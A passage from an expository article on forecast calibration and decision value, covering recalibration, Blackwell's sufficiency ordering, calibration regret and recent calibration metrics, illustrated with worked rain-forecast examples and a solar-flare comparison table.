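$$\mathbb{E}\,e(r(Z))-\mathbb{E}\,e(p(X))=\mathbb{E}\,d(r(Z),\,p(X)).$$

This follows because the expected penalty $s(x,p)$ is linear in $p$, so the average of $s(r(z),p(X))$ within a new group is $s(r(z),r(z))=e(r(z))$. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared difference between the two frequencies. Relabeling both of A's forecasts as 30% therefore increases the expected penalty by $0.4(0.6-0.3)^2+0.6(0.1-0.3)^2=0.060$.

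The result does not depend on treating the weather as random. Foster and Hart work with a finished record of forecasts and outcomes, and define the frequencies as simple averages over the days in each bin. In any such record, the refinement score is the lowest score that any relabelling of the bins could have achieved, whatever process produced the weather. (They subtract a term that is the same for every forecaster, which makes no difference here.)

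Perfect recalibration is also the best relabelling under every proper scoring rule, so nobody has to choose a rule before recalibrating. Bröcker adds that under a strictly proper rule, no other relabelling does as well. Choosing the new label partly by chance doesn't help either. DeGroot and Fienberg show that the expected score of a random label is a weighted average of the scores of the fixed labels it could become. The best fixed label does at least as well as that average.

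### Proof for decisions

Two forecasters can provide about the same amount of information and still differ in how useful they are. The calibrated forecaster who identifies 10 certainly wet days and the one who identifies 30 certainly dry days each provide about 0.19 bits about rain. But if protection costs 4 and unprotected rain costs 10, users of the first pay 40 less over the 100 days. So proving that relabelling can't add bits doesn't settle whether it can help someone decide.

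The result for scoring rules does settle it, since every decision problem gives rise to a proper scoring rule. But a direct proof is shorter and uses no entropy. Suppose a user has a rule $r$ for acting on the new forecast, such as "protect if the recalibrated forecast is above 40%". Someone who hears only the old forecast can copy this user by relabelling each number with $g$ and then applying $r$. Both of them take the same action every day. In symbols, the combined rule $r(g(x))$ is one of the rules for acting on $x$, so

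$$\max_r\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n u\big(r(g(x_t)),y_t\big)\ \le\ \max_{r'}\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n u\big(r'(x_t),y_t\big).$$

The left-hand side is the decision value of the new forecast, and the right-hand side is the decision value of the old one. Recalibration can't raise the decision value in any decision problem, no matter how many actions the user can choose from or what results they have.

The copy matches the original user every day, so the conclusion also holds for people who care about more than averages. For example, a farmer who could survive a poor average but not a single ruinous month would find no better plan with the recalibrated forecast than with the original forecast.

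If protection costs 4 and a wet day without it costs 10, the best rule with A's original forecasts is to protect when A says 90% and not when A says 60%. Perfect recalibration changes these forecasts to 60% and 10%, and the best rule is then to protect at 60% and not at 10%. Both rules protect on the same 40 days, so the user pays 220 either way: 160 for protection and 60 for the six wet days without it.

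The recalibrated version does make the best rule easier to find, because its user can take the numbers at face value.

### When does relabelling lose nothing?

The table compares A with four other forecasts for the same 100 days. The last column gives the lowest total cost if protection costs 4 and rain without protection costs 10.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Information about rain (bits) | Brier refinement loss | Lowest expense |
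|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as stated | No | 0.21 | 0.150 | 220 |
| A, perfectly recalibrated | Yes | 0.21 | 0.150 | 220 |
| A, saying 0% instead of 90% and 100% instead of 60% | No | 0.21 | 0.150 | 220 |
| A, saying 30% instead of both | Yes | 0 | 0.210 | 300 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 0.210 | 300 |

The third row is an absurd forecast, with a Brier score of 0.78, and anyone who believed it would protect on the wrong days. But no information is lost, because the relabelling is one-to-one. Anyone who knows how the labels were changed can turn 0% back into 90% and 100% back into 60%. MIT OpenCourseWare proves the general case by applying the data processing inequality twice. Going from the old labels to the new ones can't add information, and neither can going back, so both sets of labels must carry the same amount.

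In the fourth row, merging the two labels destroys all 0.21 bits of information. Someone who looked only at a reliability diagram would see a single dot on the diagonal and might conclude that the recalibration had worked.

Merging labels is not always harmful, though. Suppose A had said 60% on 30 of the 60 drier days and 55% on the other 30, and it had rained on three days in each group. Perfect recalibration would turn both numbers into 10%. Nobody could then tell which number A had stated, but that wouldn't matter, because it rains equally often after both.

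Relabelling forecasts loses no information if it is one-to-one or if it merges only forecasts with equal conditional frequencies. Any other relabelling loses information under a strictly proper rule, because the divergence in Bröcker's formula is zero only when the old and new frequencies are the same. Perfect recalibration never loses information, because it gives two forecasts the same label only if it rains equally often after both.

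Recalibration from a limited record can lose information. Rounding, binning and isotonic regression all give several forecasts the same probability, even though the true frequencies behind those forecasts may differ. Histogram binning lowered resolution in this way in Resin's comparison of recalibration methods.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado look at relabellings that, like isotonic regression, never reverse the order of two forecasts. If a user acts whenever the new forecast is at least some threshold, then a threshold on the old forecast would have selected the same days. The reverse can fail when the relabelling creates ties. For example, if isotonic regression changes forecasts of 20%, 35% and 50% all to 33%, a user of the new forecast can no longer choose to act only on the days that were given 50%.

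Merging more forecasts than this need not hurt a user who has only a single decision to make. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 0% on 63 days, 30% on 10 days and 100% on 27 days. A user who pays 4 for protection and loses 10 if it rains without protection should protect only above 40%, so 0% and 30% call for the same action. Merging them into a group of 73 days, 3 of them wet, leaves this user's total expense unchanged at 138.

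But suppose protection costs only 1, so the threshold is 10%. Before the merger, the user protects on the 30% and 100% days and pays 37. After it, the chance of rain on the 73 merged days is 4%, so the user doesn't protect on those days and pays 57. Ferrer and Ramos point out more generally that two sets of probabilities that lead to the same decisions have the same expected cost in that decision problem, but not necessarily in others. Someone who recalibrates for one known user can therefore discard distinctions that a forecaster with many users has to keep.

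### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

So far the new forecast has been a relabelling of the old one. Forecasters who work separately are harder to compare, because neither's forecast determines the other's. DeGroot and Fienberg compare them using a statistical theory about thirty years older than their work.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asks when one experiment is a better basis for decisions than another. An experiment here is anything whose result has different probabilities in different states of the world. A forecaster is an experiment in this sense, with wet and dry as the two states. Forecaster A says 90% on 24 of 30 wet days (80%) and on 16 of 70 dry days (23%). These two frequencies describe A completely as an experiment, regardless of which probabilities A uses as labels.

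Blackwell sets out two ways in which one experiment can be at least as good as another:

- The first is **more informative** than the second if, in every decision problem, a user of the first can achieve any combination of expected losses in the different states that a user of the second can achieve. (Blackwell takes this definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.)
- The first is **sufficient** for the second if somebody who sees only the result of the first can imitate the second by adding chance, so that the imitation has the right probabilities in every state.

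If one experiment is sufficient for another, it is also at least as informative, because its user can imitate the second experiment and then follow any rule for it. Blackwell proved the converse for two states, showing that if the first experiment is at least as good in every decision problem, such an imitation must exist. In 1951 it was still unknown whether this held for more than two states. For events with several outcomes, DeGroot and Fienberg rely on later results by Blackwell and others.

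Suppose a calibrated forecaster D covers the same 100 days as A. D says 50% on 50 days, of which 25 are wet, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are wet. Someone who hears only A can imitate D. Whenever A says 90%, the imitator says 50%. Whenever A says 60%, the imitator rolls a die and says 50% on a six and 10% otherwise. On average the imitator says 50% on $40+10=50$ days, of which $24+1=25$ are wet, as D does. So A is sufficient for D.

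DeGroot and Fienberg's definition of "at least as refined" uses the same kind of imitator. They call the imitator's probabilities $h(y\mid x)$ a stochastic transformation. The condition for sufficiency differs only in the second equation, which now contains the two forecasters' conditional frequencies, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\sum_x h(y\mid x)\,p_1(x)\,\nu_1(x)=p_2(y)\,\nu_2(y).$$

This matches the number of wet days after each forecast. For calibrated forecasters, $p_1(x)=x$ and $p_2(y)=y$, and substituting these gives the original equation. Sufficiency and refinement are therefore the same ordering for calibrated forecasters.

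Sufficiency also applies to miscalibrated forecasters, whereas refinement is defined only for calibrated ones. A and perfectly recalibrated A are each sufficient for the other. A is also sufficient for B, even though A has the worse Brier score. Bröcker warns that when forecasters are not calibrated, a sufficient one can score worse because its miscalibration may outweigh its advantage in resolution.

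### Testing the ordering

Trying every decision problem or searching for an $h$ would be tedious, but with two outcomes there is a simple test. For a calibrated forecaster, define

$$S(t)=\sum_{x\le t}\nu(x)\,(t-x).$$

In the cost–loss problem, suppose unprotected rain costs 1 and protection costs $t$ a day. A user who follows the forecast skips protection when the chance of rain $x$ is below $t$, and saves $t-x$ on average on each of those days. $S(t)$ is therefore the average daily saving from using the forecast rather than always protecting.

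The first of two calibrated forecasters is at least as refined as the second if and only if $S_1(t)\ge S_2(t)$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Blackwell proved the equivalent test for experiments with two states, and Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) state it for calibrated predictors in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* So if every cost–loss user does at least as well with the first forecaster as with the second, every other user does too, however complicated their decisions.

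At $t=0.4$, for example, perfectly recalibrated A saves 0.18, D saves 0.15 and B saves 0.10. The order never reverses at other values of $t$, although there are ties. DeGroot and Fienberg show that it is enough to compare the curves at the probabilities the forecasters may state, since the curves are straight in between. If two curves cross, neither forecaster is more refined than the other, and the better choice depends on the user.

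The curves also show why the converse of Blackwell's theorem holds. Suppose the first forecaster's curve is never below the second's. Blackwell draws a tangent to the upper curve at some point, and the tangent cuts the lower curve on either side of that point. He then replaces the lower curve with the tangent between the two cuts. On each day when the second forecaster's number falls between the cuts, this moves the number to one cut or the other, keeping the average the same. Repeating this at more and more points raises the lower curve until it meets the upper one. Reversing the process blurs the first forecaster's numbers into the second's, which is how the first forecaster can imitate the second.

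### Hearing both forecasters

Sufficiency compares what two forecasters can do separately, so a listener who has A may still learn something from D even though A is sufficient for D. Suppose D uses different instruments, and D's forecasts are independent of A's both among wet days and among dry days. It would then rain on about 78% of the days when A says 90% and D says 50%. The chance of rain would be 60% given A's forecast alone and 50% given D's alone.

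DeGroot and Fienberg therefore define a stronger condition. A is sufficient for the pair if, once the listener has heard A's forecast, hearing D's never changes the listener's probability of rain. Recalibration always meets this condition because the relabelled forecast is a function of the original. A listener who has A's forecast and knows A's record can ignore any relabelling of that forecast, but should not ignore D just because D is less refined.

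Feng and colleagues write that Blackwell's ordering doesn't measure how much better one forecaster is than another, and that it applies only to calibrated predictors. The second limit comes from their assumption that users take the stated probabilities at face value. For users who know how often it rains after each forecast, the ordering ranks miscalibrated forecasters the same way it ranks calibrated ones.

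### The assumptions

The data processing argument relies on several assumptions, any of which can fail in practice:

- The new forecast depends only on the old one, and perhaps on chance that has nothing to do with the event. A correction that also uses the season or a second forecaster is not a relabelling.
- The user of the old forecast knows how to read it. They know how often the event follows each stated probability, or at least which action works best after each, and this knowledge holds for the days on which they act as well as for the past record.
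- Working out what to do with the old forecast costs the user nothing.
- The user's result depends only on the action and the event. The stated number doesn't matter in itself, as it would if a law required action whenever the official forecast passed 50%.
- Recalibration changes neither the event nor what the forecaster says. The forecaster doesn't start shading the numbers because someone else is going to correct them.
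- The user has the same other evidence with either version of the forecast. Merging forecasts with equal conditional frequencies is certain to be harmless only if the user has no other evidence at all, since two forecasts that mean the same on their own may mean different things in combination with something else.

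## How can recalibration still improve decisions?

The data processing argument assumes that users already know how to interpret the forecasts. Someone who has just installed a weather app has no record of its forecasts, and will probably take a 60% chance of rain to mean 60%. Recalibration can help this user by changing what they do.

### When relabelling changes an action

Suppose again that rain costs an unprotected user 10. The table shows how much users pay over the 100 days if they take the forecasts at face value, for four different costs of protection.

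| Cost of protection | Threshold | B | A | A, perfectly recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 20% | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| 4 | 40% | 300 | 400 | 220 |
| 7 | 70% | 300 | 340 | 300 |

When protection costs 4, a user who takes A's forecasts at face value protects every day, because 90% and 60% are both above the threshold. They would do better to believe B, who knows only the base rate. Perfect recalibration turns A's 60% into 10%, so the user stops protecting on those 60 days. This costs an extra 6 on each of the six wet days but saves 4 on each of the 54 dry ones, a net saving of 180. The user's total falls to 220, which is what a user who knows A's record pays without any recalibration.

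The other rows show that recalibration helps only when it moves a forecast across the user's threshold. At a cost of 0.5, all of A's forecasts are above the 5% threshold before and after recalibration, so no decision changes. At a cost of 7, moving 60% to 10% changes no decision because both are below 70%, but moving 90% to 60% stops the user from protecting on 40 days. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the saving per day is the difference between the cost of protection and the average loss without it. Correcting A's 60% therefore saves 3 a day for a user who pays 4 for protection, 1 a day for a user who pays 2, and nothing for a user who pays 7, although the forecast is 50 percentage points too high for all three.

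### Regret as a calibration score

The same accounting works for any decision problem, however many actions it has. As before, the user's loss serves as the forecaster's penalty, and $a^*(x)$ is the user's best action if the chance of rain is $x$. If the true chance is $p$, the expected penalty for saying $x$ is

$$s(x,p)=-\big[p\,u(a^*(x),1)+(1-p)\,u(a^*(x),0)\big].$$

This rule is proper because no action beats $a^*(p)$ on average when the chance is $p$. Conversely, Foster and Hart turn a proper scoring rule into a decision problem by letting the user choose a probability as their action and treating the rule's penalty as their loss. The Brier score, for example, is the user's average loss when each loss is the squared difference between the chosen probability and the outcome.

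Now take the days on which the forecaster says $x$, when it rains with frequency $p(x)$. A user who believes the forecast chooses $a^*(x)$ and gets $-s(x,p(x))$ on average. The best single action for those days is $a^*(p(x))$, which gets $-s(p(x),p(x))$. Averaging over all the forecasts gives the face-value result and the decision value:

$$U=-\sum_x\nu(x)\,s(x,p(x)),\qquad V=-\sum_x\nu(x)\,s(p(x),p(x)).$$

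Subtracting one from the other gives Foster and Hart's identity:

$$V-U=\sum_x\nu(x)\,d(x,p(x)).$$

The left-hand side is the calibration regret, and the right-hand side is the miscalibration term of the forecaster's score under the scoring rule derived from this user's decision problem. If protection costs 4, A's term is $0.6\times3=1.8$ a day, which gives the saving of 180 over 100 days. For the user whose loss is the squared gap, the term is 0.186, the miscalibration part of A's Brier score.

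After perfect recalibration, the believing user chooses $a^*(p(x))$, the best action for each group of days. Their average result rises from $U$ to $V$, a gain equal to the regret. The regret is never negative, so perfect recalibration cannot lower the average result of a user who has only the forecast. Recalibration with badly estimated frequencies can lower it.

Acting on a nearly calibrated forecast can still cause some regret, but Foster and Hart show that every user's regret is at most a multiple of the square root of the Brier miscalibration. The multiple depends on how much the user has at stake, so a forecaster can limit users' regret without knowing anything about their decisions except the size of the stakes.

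Foster and Hart's regret is a stricter standard than the "swap regret" common in game theory, which only considers replacing an action with another every time it was taken. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 10 days, of which 4 are wet, and 90% on 30 days, all of them wet. If protection costs 5 and unprotected rain costs 10, a user who trusts the forecasts protects on all 40 days and pays 200. Never protecting would cost 340, so the user has no swap regret. But the user could have paid 190 by protecting only after the 90% forecasts, and Foster and Hart's regret counts that difference of 10.

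### The worst-off user

A forecaster who doesn't know the users' costs can't rely on a good Brier score to serve them all. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example in which it rains on half of the days. A forecaster says either 0% or 100% each day and is right 80% of the time. This gives a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for the base-rate forecast. The user has to bet on the weather every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on a dry day wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so betting on rain is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10%.

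A user who knows only the base rate always bets on rain and wins 0.4 a day on average. A user who believes the forecaster bets on dry weather after hearing 0%, is wrong on a fifth of those days, and wins only 0.3 a day on average. Perfect recalibration would turn the forecasts into 20% and 80%. Both are above 10%, so the user would always bet on rain and win 0.4. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because for any bounded proper scoring rule, Kleinberg and colleagues can construct a forecaster who scores about as well as the base rate and a user who loses substantially by believing this forecaster instead of the base rate.

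They therefore propose measuring the U-calibration error, which is the most that any user can lose by believing the forecaster rather than the base-rate forecast. Doubling a user's stakes would double the loss, so they compare users on a common scale, with every user's results between 0 and 1.

A low U-calibration error doesn't show much, because it is easy to do as well as the base-rate forecast. The earlier forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, and it rains every other day. Each forecast is closer to the outcome than 50% is, and under a proper scoring rule, moving a forecast towards the outcome never raises the penalty. So no user would do better with the base rate, and the U-calibration error is zero. But suppose a user can either guess the weather, winning 1 if right and nothing if wrong, or take a certain 0.76. A user who believes the forecasts always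 takes the 0.76, while one who knows from the record that 75% means rain and 25% means a dry day wins 1 every day.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) compares the forecaster with a perfectly recalibrated version of itself instead of with the base rate. Its measure, the calibration decision loss, is the largest calibration regret of any user, on the same scale from 0 to 1. It is zero only for a calibrated forecaster and is never smaller than the U-calibration error. Both measures are special cases of Feng and colleagues' informativeness gap, which compares any two forecasters by the most that a user who believes the forecasts could gain by switching from one to the other.

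Forecaster A's worst-off user has a threshold just below 60%. If protection costs slightly less than 6 and unprotected rain costs 10, this user protects every day. On the 60 days when the chance of rain is 10%, that wastes about 5 a day, so the regret averages about 3 a day over the whole period. The user's choice can change the cost on any one day by at most about 6, the cost of unnecessary protection. Dividing the average regret by this maximum gives a calibration decision loss of 0.5.

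### How large can the regret be?

The most common measure of miscalibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the conditional frequency. For A it is $0.4(0.3)+0.6(0.5)=0.42$. Hu and Wu relate it to the calibration decision loss (CDL):

$$\text{ECE}^2\le\text{CDL}\le2\,\text{ECE}.$$

The upper bound, which follows from a result of Kleinberg and colleagues, has a short proof. Suppose the forecaster says $x$ when the frequency is $p$. The expected gain from switching from $a^*(x)$ to $a^*(p)$ is a linear function of the chance of rain. At a chance of $x$, the gain is zero or negative, because $a^*(x)$ is the best action there. The switch changes the user's result by at most 1 on a wet day and at most 1 on a dry day, so the slope is between $-2$ and $2$. At a chance of $p$, the gain is therefore at most $2|p-x|$,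 and averaging this over the forecasts gives an upper bound of twice the ECE.

The lower bound comes from considering a single user, who chooses a number and whose loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome. This user's regret is the average squared error of the labels, which is at least the square of their average absolute error.

The true worst regret can be near either end of the range. If it always rains and the forecaster always says 99%, the ECE is 0.01 and the worst regret is about the same. If a forecaster instead uses 100 different numbers equally often, each one percentage point too high, the ECE is again 0.01, but Hu and Wu's bounds put the worst regret between 0.0001 and 0.0008. For a user with only two actions, the error matters only when it moves a forecast across the threshold. This happens only to forecasts right next to the threshold, where the two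 actions are almost equally good.

Every user's regret is a weighted sum of the regrets of users with two actions and a single threshold. On the scale from 0 to 1, the weights add up to at most 2. The worst regret among these simple users is therefore at least half of the worst regret overall, so we can bound the worst regret without searching through more complicated decisions. With the forecaster who says 75% or 25%, for example, the worst-off simple user loses about 0.17 a day, while the guesser who can take a guaranteed payment instead of guessing loses up to 0.25.

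### Tiny errors near a threshold

Like the miscalibration term of the Brier score, ECE can jump when every forecast gets a different meaningless decimal. For a forecaster who says 50% every day when it rains on half of the days, the ECE rises from zero to about 0.5. Researchers have therefore developed measures that change only slightly when the forecasts do. The distance to calibration is how far the forecasts have to move, on average, to become those of some calibrated forecaster. The smooth calibration error is

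$$\max_w\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n w(x_t)(y_t-x_t),$$

where $w$ runs over functions with values between −1 and 1 and a slope no steeper than 1. Because $w$ has to treat nearby forecasts almost alike, errors in opposite directions cancel if the forecasts are close together.

A user with a threshold can act differently on nearly identical forecasts. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, all of them dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of them wet. Moving every forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point gives 50% every day, which is calibrated. The distance to calibration is therefore only 0.0001, and the smooth calibration error is no larger. But suppose a user carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, and gets 1 for matching the weather and 0 otherwise. They carry it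 on every dry day and never on a wet one, so they get 0 every day. A user who knows the forecaster's record does the opposite and gets 1 every day. The regret is therefore 1, the largest possible on this scale.

Perfect recalibration would turn these forecasts into 0% and 100%, but that requires the record of outcomes. Hartline and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't use the record, which is to add random noise to each forecast before passing it on. If the noise is much larger than the gap between 49.99% and 50.01%, the user can hardly tell the two forecasts apart, and it rains on about half of the days whichever noisy number they hear. For a forecaster whose distance to calibration is $\varepsilon$, they show that suitable noise reduces both the ECE and the calibration decision loss to the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Noise of typical size $\sigma$ makes the forecasts wrong by about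 $\sigma$ and leaves about $\varepsilon/\sigma$ of the original error. The sum of the two is smallest when $\sigma=\sqrt\varepsilon$, which gives the square root in the bound.

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the regret falls from 1 to the order of 0.01, but most of this fall comes from destroying information. The umbrella user's average result rises only from 0 to about 0.5, which they could have had by ignoring the forecast, and the decision value falls from 1 to about 0.5. The noise therefore narrows the gap between $U$ and $V$ by both raising $U$ and lowering $V$, whereas perfect recalibration closes the gap by raising $U$ alone.

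A better method of this kind cannot avoid the square root, because Hartline and colleagues prove that it is the best possible rate for repairs that see the forecasts but not the outcomes. A forecaster who cares about users' decisions should therefore aim for low regret from the start. Hu and Wu give a procedure that learns from past outcomes and guarantees, whatever the weather, that the worst expected regret after $T$ days is of order $1/\sqrt T$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A forecaster who first aims for a small distance to calibration and then adds noise cannot guarantee better than order $1/T^{1/3}$.

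### Estimating regret from a limited record

A measure of miscalibration is most useful if it is actionable (a low value guarantees low regret) and testable (a modest record is enough to estimate it). Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that ECE is actionable but not testable, while the distance to calibration is testable but not actionable. They propose the cutoff calibration error, which checks calibration over whole intervals of forecasts, such as all those between 20% and 45%, instead of at each forecast value separately.

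An interval usually contains many days, so this error is easy to estimate, but overstatements and understatements within an interval can cancel. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* explains that the cutoff error limits the regret from missing a relabelling that keeps the forecasts in order, but not from missing other relabellings. The full swap regret can still be bounded, but the bound gets weaker as the number of actions grows.

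The same 2026 paper proves that no measure can be fully actionable and testable for users who treat every digit of a forecast as exact. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's numbers are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. In any finite record, every forecast is different, so each one can be relabelled afterwards as 0% or 100% to match what happened. A user whose loss is the squared gap between forecast and outcome then seems to have a regret of at least 1/9, however long the record is. A measure that guarantees low regret when its value is low can't be low for this record, so it can't show that the forecaster is calibrated.

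The proposed solution is to change how the user acts. The user randomly rounds the forecast to a coarser scale and then treats the rounded number as the true probability. On a scale with steps of 12.5 points, for example, a forecast of 30% becomes 37.5% with probability 0.4 and 25% otherwise, which keeps the average at 30%. The soft-binned calibration decision loss is roughly the worst regret of users who do this. Its step size balances two errors, since large steps distort the forecasts and small steps leave too few days for each number. If the loss is at most $\alpha$, every user who rounds appropriately has a swap regret of at most $4\alpha$.

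The error in estimating this measure shrinks roughly with the square root of the record's length, so a record 100 times as long makes the error about 10 times smaller. The best earlier measure with the same kind of guarantee is a binned version of ECE. Its estimation error shrinks with the cube root, so it would be only about 4.6 times smaller. In the paper's experiments, the new measure still tracked regret when the best relabelling changed the order of the forecasts, while the cutoff error did not. However, the guarantee does not cover information that the user loses by rounding.

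*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and argues that it is both testable and actionable. The impossibility proof applies to rankECE too, so it cannot both limit the regret of every user who takes forecasts at face value and fall to zero on long records from every calibrated forecaster.

### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

Some users have no record of past forecasts but know how far off the forecast could be. That limit may not settle the decision, which can also depend on whether they want to limit their average expense or their regret. Suppose the forecast is 35%, it is off by at most 10 points, and protection costs 4 against a loss of 10. The true chance is then between 25% and 45%. A user who wants to limit the average expense should protect, because protection costs 4 and going without could cost 4.5 on average. A user who wants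 to limit regret should go without, because that could waste only 0.5 on average, while protection could waste 1.5.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study users who want the best average result in the worst case. The assurance in their setting is a list of tests that the forecaster passes. Each test is a function $h$ of the forecast, and passing it means that

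$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,h(X)(Y-X)\,]=0.$$

If $h$ is always 1, the test requires only that the average forecast match the base rate. If $h$ is 1 for forecasts above 40% and 0 for the rest, then on days with forecasts above 40%, the average forecast has to match the frequency of rain. A forecaster who passes every possible test is calibrated, and the user should treat the forecasts as the actual probabilities. If the forecaster passes no tests, the user should ignore the forecast and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

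Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the other half, and the user knows only that it rains on 40% of days overall, which matches the average forecast. Protection costs 3 and unprotected rain costs 10. If the forecasts are calibrated, a user who trusts them protects only on the 60% days and pays 2.5 a day on average. But the user can't rule out that it rains on 80% of the days with the lower forecast and never on the others, in which case trusting the forecasts would cost 5.5 a day. Protecting every day always costs 3, and no other rule guarantees an average cost that low. A cautious user, who wants the lowest guaranteed average cost, therefore protects every day, as they would with the base-rate forecast.

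Believing the forecasts becomes the cautious choice well before they are fully calibrated. It is enough for them to be calibrated on average across all the days that lead the user to each action, which is called decision calibration. For a user who protects above 40%, the average forecast must match how often the event happens on the days above 40% and, separately, on the remaining days. The average result of believing the forecasts then depends only on these two averages, so it is the same however often the event follows each individual forecast. Those frequencies might match the forecasts exactly, in which case no other rule does better than believing them, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

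This matters most for forecasts with many possible outcomes, because the data needed to calibrate them fully grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Decision calibration is much easier to achieve, and one forecaster can provide it for many users at once. But a record is still valuable even when a forecast is decision-calibrated. The forecaster who said 70% on 10 days and 90% on 30 is decision-calibrated on those 40 days, because the average forecast was 85% and it rained on 34 of them. A user with no further information should still protect on all 40 days, although perfect recalibration would save them 10.

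Kiyani and colleagues also tried a cautious rule on small neural networks trained to predict numerical quantities. Training such networks to minimise squared error usually leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the networks pass one test automatically. The cautious rule did better than taking the predictions at face value when the researchers changed the data in ways that preserved this property, but slightly worse when they left the data unchanged.

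## When does a calibrated forecast lead to worse decisions than an uncalibrated one?

If someone has only one forecast to use, perfectly recalibrating it never makes their decisions worse on average. But a calibrated forecaster may be worse than an uncalibrated one at telling wet days from dry ones. Whether the uncalibrated forecaster is then the better choice depends partly on how the user interprets the forecasts.

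A user who knows both records should choose the forecaster with the higher decision value, calibrated or not. For a user who believes the stated numbers, the face-value result matters instead. Let $U_1$ and $V_1$ be the face-value result and decision value of the uncalibrated forecaster, and $U_2$ and $V_2$ those of the calibrated one. A calibrated forecaster causes no regret, so $U_2=V_2$ and

$$U_1-U_2=(V_1-V_2)-(V_1-U_1).$$

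The first bracket is the uncalibrated forecaster's advantage in sorting the days for this decision, and the second is that forecaster's calibration regret. A user who takes the forecasts at face value does better with the uncalibrated forecaster only if the advantage is larger than the regret.

### A third forecaster

Forecaster F covers the same 100 days as A and B. F gives a 90% chance of rain on the 40 days when A gives 90%, and a 10% chance on the other 60. It rains on 60% of the 40 days, so the 90% forecast is 30 points too high, but the 10% forecast is correct. F groups the days as A does, so it has the same refinement loss, 0.150. The error in the 90% forecast adds 0.036, for a Brier score of 0.186, which is better than B's 0.210.

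Suppose protection costs 4 and rain without protection costs 10. A user who takes F's forecasts at face value buys protection on the 40 days and pays 220 in total, the same as a user of A after perfect recalibration. A user who takes B's forecasts at face value pays 300, so F leads to better decisions than B even though F is uncalibrated.

If protection costs 8, the threshold rises to 80%. F's user still protects on the 40 days and pays 380 in total, 320 for protection and 60 for the other wet days. B's user still pays 300. The real chance of rain on the 40 days is 60%, so protection isn't worth buying. F's better sorting doesn't make up for the wasted money, because a user who knew the true frequencies wouldn't protect on any of the 100 days.

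The table shows the two parts of each forecast's difference from B in total expense over the 100 days. A and F have the same value in the second column because they sort the days identically.

| Cost of protection | Advantage over B in decision value | F's regret | Saved by believing F instead of B | A's regret | Saved by believing A instead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
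| 4 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 180 | −100 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 240 | −200 |
| 7 | 0 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| 8 | 0 | 80 | −80 | 80 | −80 |

Users do better believing F than B when protection costs between 1 and 6, and worse when it costs between 6 and 9. Outside the range of 1 to 9, they take the same actions whichever of the two they believe. A differs from F in only one label, but no user does better believing A than B. With a threshold below 30%, users of A and B both protect every day. Between 30% and 60%, A's user still protects every day and pays up to 300 more than B's user, who never protects. Between 60% and 90%, A's user makes the same mistake as F's user.

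A calibrated forecaster can also be safe from any uncalibrated rival. If it is sufficient for the rival in Blackwell's sense, then $V_2\ge V_1$ in every decision problem, and

$$U_2=V_2\ge V_1\ge U_1.$$

One way for a forecaster to be sufficient for a rival is to have all of the rival's evidence and use it fully. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) cites a related theorem by Holzmann and Eulert that if two forecasters both make ideal use of their evidence, and one has strictly more evidence, that one gets the better expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. The same paper cites a result by Patton that forecasters who don't make ideal use of their evidence generally rank differently under different rules.

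### Why the Brier score can mislead a user

F has a better Brier score than B, yet a user with a threshold of 80% should prefer B. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing such conflicts with a Murphy diagram. For each threshold between 0 and 1, it plots how much more a user who takes the forecasts at face value loses than they would with perfect foresight. The diagram sets the loss from rain without protection at 1 and, by convention, doubles the excess loss. The area under a forecaster's curve is that forecaster's Brier score.

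F's curve is below B's for thresholds between 10% and 60% and above it between 60% and 90%. F's gains between 30% and 60% exactly cancel its losses between 60% and 90%. Its whole lead of 0.024 therefore comes from thresholds between 10% and 30%, which are irrelevant to a user with a threshold of 80%.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) finds similar reversals with simulated forecasts. One system makes ideal use of the available information, and another forecasts too low. Neither gives a probability above 50%, so users who act only at higher probabilities never act on either system's forecasts and do equally well with both. For users who act once the probability reaches about 20%, a system that adds random noise to its forecasts is more useful than either the one that forecasts too low or one that forecasts too high.

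### Solar flares, recessions and heart disease

Some real forecasters are also better calibrated than others but worse at sorting. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares on 577 days in 2016 and 2017, 30% of which had flares of at least class C1.0.

| Source of the forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
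| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

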